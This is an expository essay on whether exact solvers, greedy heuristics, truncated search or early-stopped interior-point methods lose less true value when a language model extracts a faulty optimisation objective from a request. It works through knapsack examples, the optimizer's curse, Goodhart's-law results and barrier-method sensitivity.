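# Exact solvers, heuristics and early stopping when the objective contains errors

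## Objectives taken from language, and the methods that optimise them

Mathematical optimisation is the search for the best solution to a decision problem, such as scheduling deliveries, planning production or choosing investments. Someone first writes the problem as a formula to maximise or minimise, together with the limits that any plan must respect. A program called a solver then looks for the plan that scores best. Writing the formula used to take a specialist, but in the last few years researchers have built systems in which a large language model writes it from a description in ordinary language. The model can get the formula wrong and still produce code that runs without an error message.

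A solver optimises a wrong formula as thoroughly as a right one. This raises the question of whether a weaker method, one that falls short of the best score, does less harm when the formula contains an error.

In the knapsack problem, the task is to choose items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Kumabe and Yoshida (2024), in *Average sensitivity of the Knapsack Problem*, mention hiring and the selection of government projects as examples. In a small case, the weight limit is 10, item A weighs 6 and is worth 30, and items B and C weigh 5 each and are worth 24 each. A simple rule takes items in order of value per unit of weight for as long as they fit. A is worth 5 per unit and the other two are worth 4.8, so the rule packs A first. That leaves 4 units of room, too little for B or C, and the total value is 30. A solver that accounts for every combination finds that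 B and C together weigh exactly 10 and are worth 48.

Suppose that C is truly worth 3 but the language model read the figure as 24. The solver still packs B and C, which together are worth only 27. The simple rule still packs A, which is worth 30, and does better by 3 because it never reached the combination that contained the error. If C had really been worth 24, the same rule would have done worse than the solver by 18.

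### From request to decision

*OptiMUS* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell, 2023) is one of the early systems of this kind. A language model takes a structured description of the problem and writes a mathematical formulation, which specifies the variables to decide, the constraints and the objective (the formula to optimise). It then turns this into Python code that reads the data from a separate file and calls a solver. If the code crashes, the language model receives the error message and revises the code until it runs or the system reaches a fixed number of attempts. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence, from description to mathematical model to solver code, where running the code yields either a value for the objective or a failure. The user then receives the solution and acts on it.

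For the knapsack, the formulation has one variable per item, equal to 1 if the item goes in and 0 if it stays out:

maximise 30a + 24b + 24c

subject to 6a + 5b + 5c ≤ 10, with a, b and c each equal to 0 or 1.

The formula in the first line is the *extracted objective*, which the language model took from the request and passed to the solver. The *true objective*, the measure of value the user wants optimised, is 30a + 24b + 3c. An *objective error* is any difference between the two. Here the error is in a single coefficient, and the weight constraint is correct.

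Nothing in the solver's input could reveal the mistake. A solver can report that no plan satisfies the constraints, or that the objective can grow without limit, because both faults are mathematical. But a coefficient of 24 is as valid mathematically as a coefficient of 3, and the request that would show which is right is not in the input. Yilun Hao and colleagues at MIT built a similar pipeline around a solver. According to the MIT News article *Researchers teach LLMs to solve complex planning challenges*, the solver gives the right answer when its inputs are correct, and mistakes in the solution come from the formulation.

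Zhou and colleagues call the undetected kind of mistake a semantic error. The code runs and returns a value, but the model behind it does not match what the request meant, and running the code does not reveal the mismatch. Such errors range from one wrong number to code that maximises where the formulation minimises, which has its own category in the *OptArgus* (2026) checker. They are common enough that formulations in the *NLData2Opt* (2026) tests compiled more often than they reached the correct objective value.

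In OptiMUS, the language model writes tests that check whether the output has the right format, whether the solution respects the constraints, and whether its numbers agree with one another. The packing of B and C, with a weight of 10 and a value of 24 + 24 = 48, would pass all three. The MIT framework also has the language model assess the finished plan, which can catch an omitted constraint, such as the rule that a company cannot ship a negative quantity of coffee. But that assessment relies on general knowledge, which doesn't include what C is worth to this user. The failure analysis in *PEARL* (2026) finds a similar limit to solver feedback. Logs and compiler errors are very useful for dealing with crashes and infeasible models, but they don't reveal some mismatches with the intended problem.

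### Linear programs, mixed-integer programs and vertices

A solution is *feasible* if it satisfies every constraint, and the *feasible region* is the set of all feasible solutions. The knapsack has five feasible solutions: nothing, A alone, B alone, C alone, and B with C. Any other combination weighs at least 11.

In a *linear program*, the objective and constraints are all linear, meaning that each variable contributes in proportion to its size, and the variables can take fractional values. A *mixed-integer linear program* is the same except that some variables must be whole numbers. The knapsack problem is a special case in which all of them must be. Requiring whole numbers generally makes problems much harder. *What is the Best Way to Do Something?* (Serra, 2025) explains that there are algorithms for linear programs whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem,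 but nobody knows of such an algorithm for the integer versions.

Dropping the whole-number requirement turns an integer program into its *linear relaxation*. The relaxed knapsack can hold four fifths of an item, and its feasible region becomes a solid cube with sides of length 1, minus the piece that the weight limit cuts off. The corners of this region are its *vertices*. If a linear program over a bounded region has an optimum, at least one vertex is optimal. The relaxed knapsack reaches its highest value, 49.2, at the vertex where it holds all of A and four fifths of B. The vertex with all of A and four fifths of C also gives 49.2, as does every point on the edge between the two.

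Because the two corners tie when the coefficient of C is 24, a small change in that coefficient can make the optimum jump from one end of the edge to the other. At 24.1 only the corner with C is optimal, and at 23.9 only the corner with B is.

### What the methods do

An *exact solver* returns a solution that is provably best for the objective it received. For integer problems the usual method is branch-and-bound, which solves the relaxation to obtain a bound, splits the problem in two on a variable that came out fractional, and discards every branch whose bound cannot beat the best whole-number solution found so far. In the knapsack the first bound is 49.2, and after a few splits the solver holds B and C at 48 with no branch left that could exceed it. (Commercial solvers accept a small tolerance in the proof, which makes no difference here.)

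A *heuristic* returns a usable solution without proving that it is the best. The *greedy heuristic* builds a solution one choice at a time by immediate gain and never revises a choice. The rule used to pack A is the standard greedy heuristic for knapsacks. A's *optimality gap*, the best possible value of the extracted objective minus the value A achieves, is 48 − 30 = 18.

*Truncated search* examines only some of the possible solutions, or looks only a limited number of steps ahead. Serra gives an everyday example, a one-line setting that stops the solver after ten minutes. The user then has to check the log to see whether the solver found a solution and whether it proved that solution optimal. A search of the knapsack that stops at the first feasible packing might return A, or B with C, or B alone, depending on which branch it explores first.

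*Interior-point methods* solve linear programs and other problems with continuous variables. The older simplex method moves along the edges of the feasible region from vertex to vertex, whereas interior-point methods travel through the inside, as Allamigeon, Dadush and colleagues (2022) describe in *Interior point methods are not worse than Simplex*. They add a logarithmic term to the objective that penalises closeness to the boundary, and shrink its weight, μ, step by step towards zero. For each μ there is exactly one best point, and these points form a curve, the *central path*. Catteau, Glancy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Central Path Art* that, for a bounded region, the curve runs from the analytic centre, the point that maximises the product of all the constraints' slacks, to an optimum of the linear program. *Early stopping* means halting an iterative method like this one before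 it converges. In the relaxed knapsack, stopping while μ is still positive leaves a fraction of each of the three items in the solution.

### True loss, disappointment and stability

One can judge a method under a faulty objective by how much the user loses, how far the result falls below the forecast, or how much the solution changes when the objective changes. Arguments about weak and strong optimisation often switch between these measures, and the same choice can do well by one and badly by another.

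*True loss* is the value of the best solution under the true objective minus the true value of the solution chosen. Researchers who train models to predict the coefficients of optimisation problems call it regret. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) defines it for the solution that is optimal under the predicted coefficients, but the definition also works for a greedy choice or an interrupted search. True loss is never negative for a feasible solution, and it is zero exactly when that solution is optimal under the true objective, as *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) notes for its own version of regret. Both properties require correct constraints. If a weight limit is wrong, the solver could return a packing that does not fit, and its true loss would mean little.

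*Disappointment* is the chosen solution's value under the extracted objective minus its true value. In all four rows below, C has a value of 24 under the extracted objective.

| True worth of C | Method | Choice | Extracted value | True value | True loss | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Exact | B, C | 48 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | Greedy | A | 30 | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| 3 | Exact | B, C | 48 | 27 | 3 | 21 |
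| 3 | Greedy | A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The greedy choice causes no disappointment in any row of the table, but its loss in the second row is larger than the exact solver's loss in any row. In the third row, the user expected 48 from the exact solver and got 27, while the best packing was worth 30. The disappointment of 21 is therefore seven times the true loss of 3. Which method does better on average depends on how often the misreading occurs.

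The term disappointment comes from Smith and Winkler's *The optimizer's curse* (2006). They showed that a decision maker who takes value estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. In their simplest example, quoted in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and their estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. The true loss is always zero, because no option was better than the one chosen.

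Mandi and colleagues observe that, in a knapsack problem, overestimating the values of items that already belong in the best packing makes the predictions worse but doesn't change the decision. If a language model doubled all three values in the example, the exact solver would still pack B and C. The user would expect 96 and receive 48, which is still the most any packing could give.

*Stability* is how little a method's solution changes when the objective changes slightly. One can measure it by comparing two runs of the method, without knowing the true objective. Kumabe and Yoshida measure something close to it, the average change in the packing after one item is removed. The Lipschitz constant in *Lipschitz Continuous Algorithms for Graph Problems* (2022) is even closer to stability. It relates the change in an algorithm's output to the change in its input weights.

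In the knapsack problem, the exact solver switches when the coefficient of C passes 6, because B and C together are then worth more than A. If C is truly worth 5.9 and the language model gives 6.1, the solver packs B and C instead of A. Every item in the solution changes, but the true loss is 0.1. The same error does not affect the greedy rule, which switches at 25, where C overtakes A in value per unit of weight. If the coefficient changes from 24.9 to 25.1, the greedy rule starts with C instead of A, while the exact solver's solution stays the same.

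Stability alone is also easy to achieve. A rule that always leaves the knapsack empty gives the same answer under every objective and never delivers less value than predicted, but its true loss is the entire value of the best packing.

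## The argument that weaker optimisation protects, premise by premise

The argument for weaker methods has three premises: exact solvers choose extreme solutions, extreme solutions are more likely than others to be overestimated, and weaker methods stop before reaching them. The conclusion is that weaker methods lose less true value when the objective contains errors.

The premises leave out the cost of stopping short. A weaker method gives up extracted value equal to its optimality gap, and some of that value may be real. Since true value is extracted value minus disappointment, the following holds for any heuristic and any exact solver:

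heuristic's true value − exact solver's true value = (exact solver's disappointment − heuristic's disappointment) − optimality gap

So the heuristic does better only when it reduces disappointment by more than its optimality gap. In the knapsack where C was truly worth 3, the greedy rule reduced disappointment from 21 to 0 with a gap of 18, so its solution was truly worth 3 more than the exact one. Where C was truly worth 24, there was no disappointment to reduce, and the greedy solution was worth 18 less. All three premises can be true while the conclusion is false, because they don't imply that the reduction exceeds the gap.

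### Extreme corners and extreme scores

A solution can be extreme because it lies at a corner of the feasible region or because its score is extreme. Linear programming typically uses the geometric sense, but that sense doesn't separate strong methods from weak ones. Every packing of whole items is a corner of the relaxed knapsack's region, including A alone and the empty knapsack, so a heuristic that packs whole items always returns a corner. An interior-point run that stops early instead returns a mix of several corners, but under a linear objective the value of that mix is only a weighted average of the corners' values.

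The argument depends on the other sense. An exact solver returns the solution with the highest extracted score, whatever the shape of the region, and one would expect to find overestimation among high scores.

A heuristic's score is lower by definition, but its error can still be larger. Suppose the language model reads B and C correctly but values A at 30 when it is worth 3. The exact solver packs B and C and delivers 48, the best possible. The greedy rule packs A first, because 30 for a weight of 6 looks like the best rate, and the user receives 3. The heuristic's disappointment is 27 and the exact solver's is 0, even though the heuristic stopped 18 short of the top score. Overestimating an item moves it up the greedy order, so a greedy method can pack a misread item that the exact solver leaves out.

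### The optimizer's curse

The premise about over-representation has the most support. It rests on the optimizer's curse, described by Smith and Winkler. Even when the error for each option averages zero, the option with the highest estimate is likely to rank first partly because of a favourable error.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high, since that is why the decision maker chose it, and a true value no higher. Its disappointment, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's. The truly best option's disappointment averages zero, because which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates. The chosen option's average disappointment is therefore zero or more.

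The optimiser's curse grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly. In Smith and Winkler's example with equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten.

The disappointment also depends on how far apart the options' true values are. Smith and Winkler considered three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ. In this example, the disappointment is greatest, at 0.85, when Δ = 0, where the options are equal and no choice loses any true value. For Δ = 1, Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* gives 0.54, replacing the 0.22 that a simulation error had produced in the original article. The decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time when Δ = 1, and each wrong choice loses at least 1 in true value, so the true loss averages at least 0.27. For Δ = 3, the disappointment is only 0.07 and the choice is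 right 98% of the time.

The curse is weaker when options share errors. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each equally likely to be rated too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one option is overestimated, and the decision maker then chooses an overestimated option. If the errors always move together, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average disappointment is zero. For example, every plan for developing an oil field may use the same estimate of the oil in it. If that estimate enters every plan's value in the same way, a mistake in it raises or lowers all the values together and gives no plan an advantage over the others.

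Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, link disappointment to true loss for randomised experiments in which a firm adopts the treatment with the best measured result. In the terms used here, their identity is:

disappointment = true loss + (highest estimate − best true value)

In the knapsack with C misread, that is 21 = 3 + (48 − 30). The bracket can be large when the loss is small. Berman and colleagues simulated several corrections for the winner's curse, which is another name for the same effect. The corrections often improved the forecast of how the winner would perform, but choosing the option with the highest uncorrected average minimised true loss at every effect size except zero, where the choice makes no difference. This is evidence against moving away from the top estimate merely because it is probably too high. However, the simulations had few options with similar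 measurement noise in each, while an optimiser often faces many options with unequal noise.

### More search under independent normal errors

In the standard textbook case, each option's true value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the extracted objective adds an independent normal error with the same mean and variance. The extracted value then has variance 2. True value and error each contribute half of that variance, so on average half of any extracted value is real and half is error.

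The highest of 10 standard normal draws averages 1.54. The extracted values have a standard deviation of √2, so the top one averages 1.54 × √2 = 2.18. Half of this, 1.09, is true value and the other half is disappointment. With 100 options, the top extracted value averages 3.55, so true value and disappointment average 1.77 each.

The table compares an exhaustive search of the full set of 100 options with searches of a random part of it. The truly best of the 100 is worth 2.51 on average.

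| Options searched | Top extracted value | True value | Disappointment | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.51 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.73 |

More search raises both disappointment and true value. Choosing the search over 10 options as safer because its disappointment is lower would nearly double the true loss. That search has an optimality gap of 1.37 but reduces disappointment by only half that amount.

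A fuller search still raises the expected true value when errors are larger. If the error has a variance of 9, only a tenth of the extracted value is real. Searching 100 options instead of 10 raises the expected true value from 0.49 to 0.79, while disappointment rises from 4.38 to 7.14. The forecast is nearly worthless, but the ranking still contains some information, and a fuller search uses more of it.

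Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the normal case to errors that depend on the true value. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. They represent stronger optimisation by a rising threshold m that the measured value has to exceed. If a is the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between the two, the expected true value above a high threshold is approximately

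m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the fraction is one half, as in the table. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true value varies more than the error does, which makes the fraction always positive. They call the result benign. As the threshold rises, the measure becomes less correlated with true value among the options above it, but the average true value of those options continues to rise.

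When the errors vary more than the true values do, a + c can be negative. The clearest case is a reversed objective, in which the extracted value is the true value with a minus sign in front. The error is then minus twice the true value, so a = 1, b = 4 and c = −2. The fraction is −1, which means that each unit of extracted value the optimiser gains lowers the true value by one unit. An exact solver therefore returns the worst solution, and almost any weaker method does better.

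For independent errors, the benign result extends beyond normal distributions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper on learned reward scores for language models, proves a theorem for errors whose probability falls faster than any exponential as the errors get larger. If true value has no upper limit, selecting for ever higher measured value then brings arbitrarily high true value.

### A guarantee when no solution is badly misvalued

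One can also drop probability altogether and ask only how large the errors can be. Suppose the extracted objective misvalues every feasible solution by at most d, in either direction. Let x\* be the truly best solution and x the one that the method chooses. The true loss splits into three parts:

true loss = [true value of x\* − extracted value of x\*] + [extracted value of x\* − extracted value of x] + [extracted value of x − true value of x].

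The first and last brackets are each at most d, by assumption. For an exact solver, the middle bracket is at most zero because no solution has a higher extracted value than the one the solver returns. The solver's true loss is therefore at most 2d. For a heuristic with optimality gap g, the middle bracket is at most g, so the true loss is at most 2d + g.

The exact solver's bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose two solutions are truly worth 2d and 0, and the extracted objective underestimates the better one by d and overestimates the worse one by d. Both then score d, so an exact solver may return the worse one, for a true loss of 2d.

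Under the uniform assumption, the exact solver has the better guarantee, and the heuristic's guarantee is worse by exactly its gap. The heuristic can still get the better result. In the knapsack with C misread, d is 21, so the exact solver's loss is at most 42 and the greedy rule's is at most 60, but the exact solver actually lost 3 and the greedy rule lost 0.

The bound is loose partly because d is the largest error on any feasible solution, whether or not a method would ever choose that solution. In the normal example with 100 options, the largest error in either direction averages about 2.75, so the bound averages about 5.5, while the actual loss averages 0.73. Researchers who optimise from data use a similar bound. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) describes how to bound the chance of an over-optimistic forecast for the chosen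 decision by the chance that the largest error over all decisions exceeds some margin, and notes that this margin can be wider than a particular problem needs.

In the proof, only two errors enter the true loss, the one at the truly best solution and the one at the chosen solution. If a heuristic only reaches solutions that the objective misvalues by at most d′, where d′ < d, its true loss is at most d + d′ + g. This bound is below 2d when g < d − d′. A defender of weaker methods therefore has to show that the errors are uneven, that the heuristic avoids the large ones, and that it doesn't give up too much extracted value in doing so.

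### One bad outlier among a hundred options

Errors in the extracted objective can be concentrated in a single option. Suppose that 99 options have standard normal true values and the objective scores them all correctly. The hundredth is worth −5, but the language model scores it at +10. A full search almost always picks the hundredth option, because a standard normal value hardly ever comes near 10, and the true value of that choice is −5.

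A search over 10 options drawn at random misses the bad option nine times in ten and then returns an option worth 1.539 on average. Otherwise it picks the bad option, which is worth −5. Its overall average is therefore 0.9 × 1.539 − 0.1 × 5, or about 0.885. The smaller search has an average optimality gap of about 7.6, but it reduces the average disappointment from 15 to 1.5.

The advantage comes from a low chance of encountering the error, and it disappears as the search grows. Examining 8 options gives the best average, 0.91. The average falls to slightly below zero at 30 options and to −1.38 at 50.

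The example also depends on how bad the misread option is. If it is still read as +10 but is worth 2, the full search delivers 2 and the search over 10 options averages about 1.58. The smaller search does better only if the misread option is worth less than 1.54, the average value of the best of 10 ordinary options.

The comparison also depends on how often the misreading happens. When the language model reads the option correctly as −5, full search yields about 2.50 and the search over 10 yields about 1.53. If the misreading occurs in fewer than about 14% of requests, full search is still better on average, though a user who cannot tolerate a −5 might accept the lower average.

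### Heavy-tailed errors

An error distribution has a heavy tail when very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Under a power law, for example, doubling the size of an error divides its frequency by a roughly constant factor, however large the error already is. An extremely high extracted value tends to combine a good option with a favourable error when true values and errors are both normally distributed, but it is much more likely to come from one huge error when the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are ordinary.

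In a crude version of this, which changes the previous example only slightly, every option has a standard normal true value and a 1% chance of being overestimated by a random amount between zero and a million, regardless of how good it is. A search returns the best option it examined unless it examined an overestimated one, in which case it returns an option whose true value is zero on average. The expected true value of the returned option is 1.39 for a search over 10 options and peaks at about 1.53 for a search over 22. It falls to 0.92 for 100 options and practically to zero for 1,000.

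El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, derive several versions of this result for independent errors. If the true value is evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, stronger selection raises the expected true value up to a point, after which it stays level. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true value has, the measure and the true value become negatively correlated among the top options, and they say it may then be critical to stop maximising the measure. Their rule of thumb bases the stopping point on the overall correlation between the measure and the true value. With a correlation of 0.99, selecting a smaller fraction than the top 14% can be counter-productive. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, and an exact solver selects a single solution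 out of what may be billions.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* provides the best theoretical support for the argument. It gives conditions on the tails under which all of the selection pressure goes into the error and none into true value, so the expected true value returns to that of an average option. However, while errors are independent of true value, even the strongest optimisation cannot on average do worse than a random pick. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains that unbounded harm cannot arise under this assumption. A weaker search can still be much better than a random pick, as in the example with 22 options, so stopping early can help here too.

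A strong optimiser does worse on average than a random pick only if the errors favour bad options. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a family of such cases, in which true value is never negative and options with a true value near zero are the most likely to have huge overestimates. As the threshold rises, the expected true value falls towards zero. Within this family, a thinner tail makes the fall faster, so knowing how heavy the tail is is not enough to tell how much harm optimisation does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected true value falls without limit, although the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, and only the thickness of its tail changes.

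### Options that differ in reliability

Errors can also be unequal because the objective rests on good information about some options and poor information about others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal notes that a poorly measured option can then rank above a better one simply because it is more uncertain. A comment on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* points to a related result in a 2012 article by Denrell and Liu. If reliability varies enough between options, the option with the highest estimate is predictably the wrong choice, as well as being overestimated.

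In an example with 100 options, the true values follow a standard normal distribution. The extracted objective is exact for 50 of them and adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 3 for the other 50. Full search nearly always chooses from the noisy half, because the highest scores are there, and the true value of its choice averages 0.71. A search restricted to the exact half averages 2.25.

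However, a search over 10 options drawn at random from all 100 delivers only about 0.6. It examines fewer options but still favours the noisy ones among them. Searching less does not help here, and the restricted search does better only because it leaves out the unreliable options.

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to combine each estimate with prior expectations and rank the options by the result, so that unreliable estimates move further towards the average. In this example the exact estimates stay as they are and the noisy ones shrink to a tenth of their size. An exact solver can then search all 100 options and also obtain about 2.25. If one knows which parts of the objective are unreliable and corrects for them, there is no need to weaken the solver. Ben-Haim objects that the remedy needs probability distributions and that it is not clear where they should come from. A pipeline that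 passes the solver one number per coefficient does not supply them.

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, give an example in which the decision maker has only data. They built a portfolio of 40 assets from 100 observations, optimising it against the worst case within a certain distance of the observed data. A distance of zero means optimising the observed average. True performance was best at a moderate distance, so optimising the estimate directly was not the best policy. The improvement came from changing the objective, not from stopping the optimiser early.

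### An accurate model and a worthless choice

The remaining case is an objective that is accurate almost everywhere but badly wrong in a region that the data rarely cover. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) models this case with a single decision, a treatment level t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises linearly from 0 to a maximum, y_max, at a level t₀ just below 1, then drops steeply to 0 at t = 1. An analyst has unlimited, noiseless data on treatment levels drawn uniformly at random, and fits a straight line through the origin.

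Suppose y_max is 100 and t₀ is 0.98. The fitted line predicts an outcome of 99t. Its mean squared error over the whole range is about 66, or a typical error of about 8 on a scale of 100. The line rises throughout, so the optimiser chooses t = 1, where the line predicts 99. The true outcome there is 0, while t = 0.98 would have given 100.

Narrowing the drop can make the fit as accurate as we like without improving the decision. If the drop takes up a fraction ε of the range, with ε no more than a half, the mean squared error is at most ε × y_max² / 3. The error therefore tends to zero as the drop narrows, but the chosen treatment is still worth nothing. Stability between samples does not protect against this problem in the model either, because with unlimited data a second line fitted to separate data is the same as the first.

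Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sharp drop from best to worst is unlikely in practice with one variable. They needed the drop because their model is so simple. They argue that many variables leave far more room for regions where the predictions are too high and the data are sparse.

They used the model to examine false promises and did not compare strong and weak optimisers, but the comparison is easy to make. A search that tries 10 random treatment levels and chooses the one with the highest prediction usually ends up below 0.98, and the true outcome averages about 83. With 1,000 random levels, the search nearly always ends up close to 1, and the average falls to about 5. The exact optimum gives a true outcome of 0. The argument for weaker methods holds fully here because the error lies exactly where the prediction peaks.

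Bastani and colleagues' other evidence concerns only disappointment. They found 55 articles in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 calculated the improvement from a model rather than by a model-free method. Bastani and colleagues then simulated the placement of refugees in cities, where no assignment could beat a random one. The standard evaluation still reported employment gains of around 60%, all of them illusory. But because no assignment was better than random, a weaker optimiser could not have saved any true employment either.

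Even in the single-treatment model, the result depends on where the error lies. Suppose the true outcome rises steadily to 100 at t = 1 but is zero in a narrow band between 0.50 and 0.52. The fitted line again rises throughout and doesn't show the drop. An exact optimiser chooses t = 1 and achieves a true outcome of 100, while a search over 10 random levels averages about 91.

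## Interior-point methods stopped before a vertex

The smaller searches in the previous examples avoided an error by not examining the option that contained it. An interior-point method that stops early uses every coefficient, including the wrong ones, but has not reached the vertex that is optimal for them. Its solution changes gradually when a coefficient changes, while the exact solution of a linear program either stays the same or jumps.

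### Cost ranges and jumps between vertices

In the relaxed knapsack, the optimum is the corner with A and four fifths of B as long as C's coefficient is below 24. B is worth 4.8 per unit of weight and C weighs 5, so replacing B with C loses value whether C's coefficient is 23, 3 or −100. Between 24 and 25, the optimum is the corner with A and four fifths of C. Above 25, C is also worth more than A per unit of weight, and the optimum holds all of C and five sixths of A.

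Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simplex Initialization*, give the general version for a linear program that minimises c·x subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0. At a vertex, one group of variables N is zero, and the constraints alone fix the remaining group B, at x_B = A_B⁻¹b. The costs do not appear in this formula, so changing them cannot move the vertex. They only decide whether it is optimal, which it is when

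c_N − A_Nᵀ(A_Bᵀ)⁻¹c_B ≥ 0.

Each entry on the left is a *reduced cost*, the net change in the objective when one of the zero variables rises by one unit and the variables in B adjust. The conditions are linear in c, so each vertex is optimal for a cone of cost vectors. The solution changes only when c crosses from one cone into another.

The solution jumps at such a crossing, but the true loss does not. If ĉ is the extracted cost vector, x̂ its exact solution and x\* the truly best one, then ĉ·x̂ is at most ĉ·x\*, and therefore

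true loss = c·(x̂ − x\*) ≤ (c − ĉ)·(x̂ − x\*).

A small coefficient error can therefore cause only a small loss, however far the solution moves. In the earlier packing example, every item changed but the loss was only 0.1. A large change in the solution is inconvenient for anyone who has to reschedule staff or lorries, but by itself it is weak evidence of a large loss.

### The barrier and its weight

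For a region defined by m inequalities, let sᵢ(x) be the slack in the i-th one, meaning how far x is from violating it. The logarithmic barrier is

φ(x) = −Σ log sᵢ(x),

and the central path consists of the points x(μ) that minimise c·x + μφ(x) as the weight μ falls. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, puts the weight on the cost instead and minimises t c·x + φ(x), which gives the same points with t = 1/μ. The method raises t by a small factor at a time and takes a Newton step towards each new minimiser, starting from the previous point. Because t rises slowly enough for the step to work, the iterates stay close to the path, and x(μ) is a good approximation of what a user gets by stopping at weight μ.

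Stopping there has a known maximum price. At the minimiser, c equals −μ times the gradient of φ. Substituting this into the optimality gap gives

c·x(μ) − c·x\* = μ × (m − Σ sᵢ\*/sᵢ) ≤ mμ,

where x\* is now the optimum of the extracted objective, sᵢ\* is the slack there and sᵢ the slack at x(μ). With seven inequalities, as in the relaxed knapsack, and μ = 1, stopping gives up at most 7 in extracted value.

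### Sensitivity to the costs

The minimiser satisfies c + μ∇φ(x) = 0. Differentiating this with respect to c gives I + μH (dx/dc) = 0, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of φ, its Hessian, at x(μ). The sensitivity of the barrier solution is therefore

dx/dc = −(1/μ) H⁻¹.

If there are also equality constraints Ax = b, the solution can only move in directions that preserve them. Let the columns of Z span those directions. The formula then becomes

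dx/dc = −(1/μ) Z(ZᵀHZ)⁻¹Zᵀ.

The sensitivity depends on μ through H as well as through the factor 1/μ. A constraint with slack s contributes terms of order 1/s² to H. Near a vertex that is clearly optimal, the slacks shrink in proportion to μ, so H grows like 1/μ² and the sensitivity falls towards zero. This matches the exact solution, which doesn't move while the cost vector stays inside the vertex's cone. Where two vertices tie, the path leads to a point between them, the slacks along the edge stay large, and the sensitivity grows like 1/μ. As μ falls, the smooth response therefore becomes steeper near the tie and flatter everywhere else, approaching a jump.

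When C's coefficient in the relaxed knapsack rises from 23.9 to 24.1, close to a tie, the exact solution jumps from no C to four fifths of C, while the barrier solution with μ = 1 goes only from about 0.56 of C to 0.57.

### One variable with a misread sign

The smallest example has a single variable x between 0 and 1 and the objective of minimising cx. The exact solution is 0 if c is positive and 1 if c is negative. The barrier version minimises cx − μ log x − μ log(1 − x). Setting the derivative to zero leads to a quadratic equation with the solution

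x = [c + 2μ − √(c² + 4μ²)] / 2c.

With μ = 0.1, this gives x = 0.618 at c = −0.1 and x = 0.382 at c = +0.1. Between these two values of c, the exact solution jumps from 1 to 0, while the barrier solution falls by 0.236. The sensitivity formula gives a decrease close to this. At c = 0, x is 0.5 and H is 8, so the slope is −1/(8 × 0.1) = −1.25, and increasing c by 0.2 should reduce x by 0.25.

Suppose the true coefficient is +0.1, so the best choice is x = 0. If the language model gets the sign right, the exact solution has no loss and the barrier solution has a loss of 0.1 × 0.382 = 0.038. If the model gives −0.1 instead, the exact solver chooses x = 1, for a loss of 0.1, while the barrier solution has a loss of 0.062. The table also includes results for two other weights.

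| Barrier weight μ | True loss, sign correct | True loss, sign misread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 0.038 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.051 |

The two losses add up to 0.1 in every row. Whatever the barrier saves when the sign is wrong, it costs when the sign is right. If the model misreads the sign with probability p, and q is the barrier solution under the correct sign, the barrier's average loss minus the exact solver's is

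0.1 × q × (1 − 2p).

This is positive for every μ whenever p is below one half. The barrier solution therefore does better on average only if the language model gets the sign wrong more often than right. Even then, reversing the sign and solving exactly is better. At p = 0.6, the average loss is 0.060 for the exact solver, 0.052 for the barrier solution with μ = 0.1, and 0.040 for the exact solver with the sign reversed.

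The barrier reduces the worst-case loss from 0.1 to 0.062. A very large μ brings it down to almost 0.05, the lowest any x can achieve here. That solution is at the midpoint of the interval and hardly depends on the request.

### The limits of hedging with a linear objective

The threshold is one half when the error reverses the coefficient's sign without changing its size, but it can be lower with other errors. In the relaxed knapsack, suppose the language model gives C a coefficient of 24.1, which is either right or should be 3. The exact solver takes all of A and four fifths of C, and the barrier solution with μ = 1 takes roughly 0.69 of A, 0.56 of B and 0.57 of C. If the coefficient is right, the exact solver loses nothing and the barrier solution loses 1.4. If it should be 3, the exact solver loses 16.8 and the barrier solution loses 13.4. The barrier solution is therefore better on average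 if the probability of a misreading is above about 29%.

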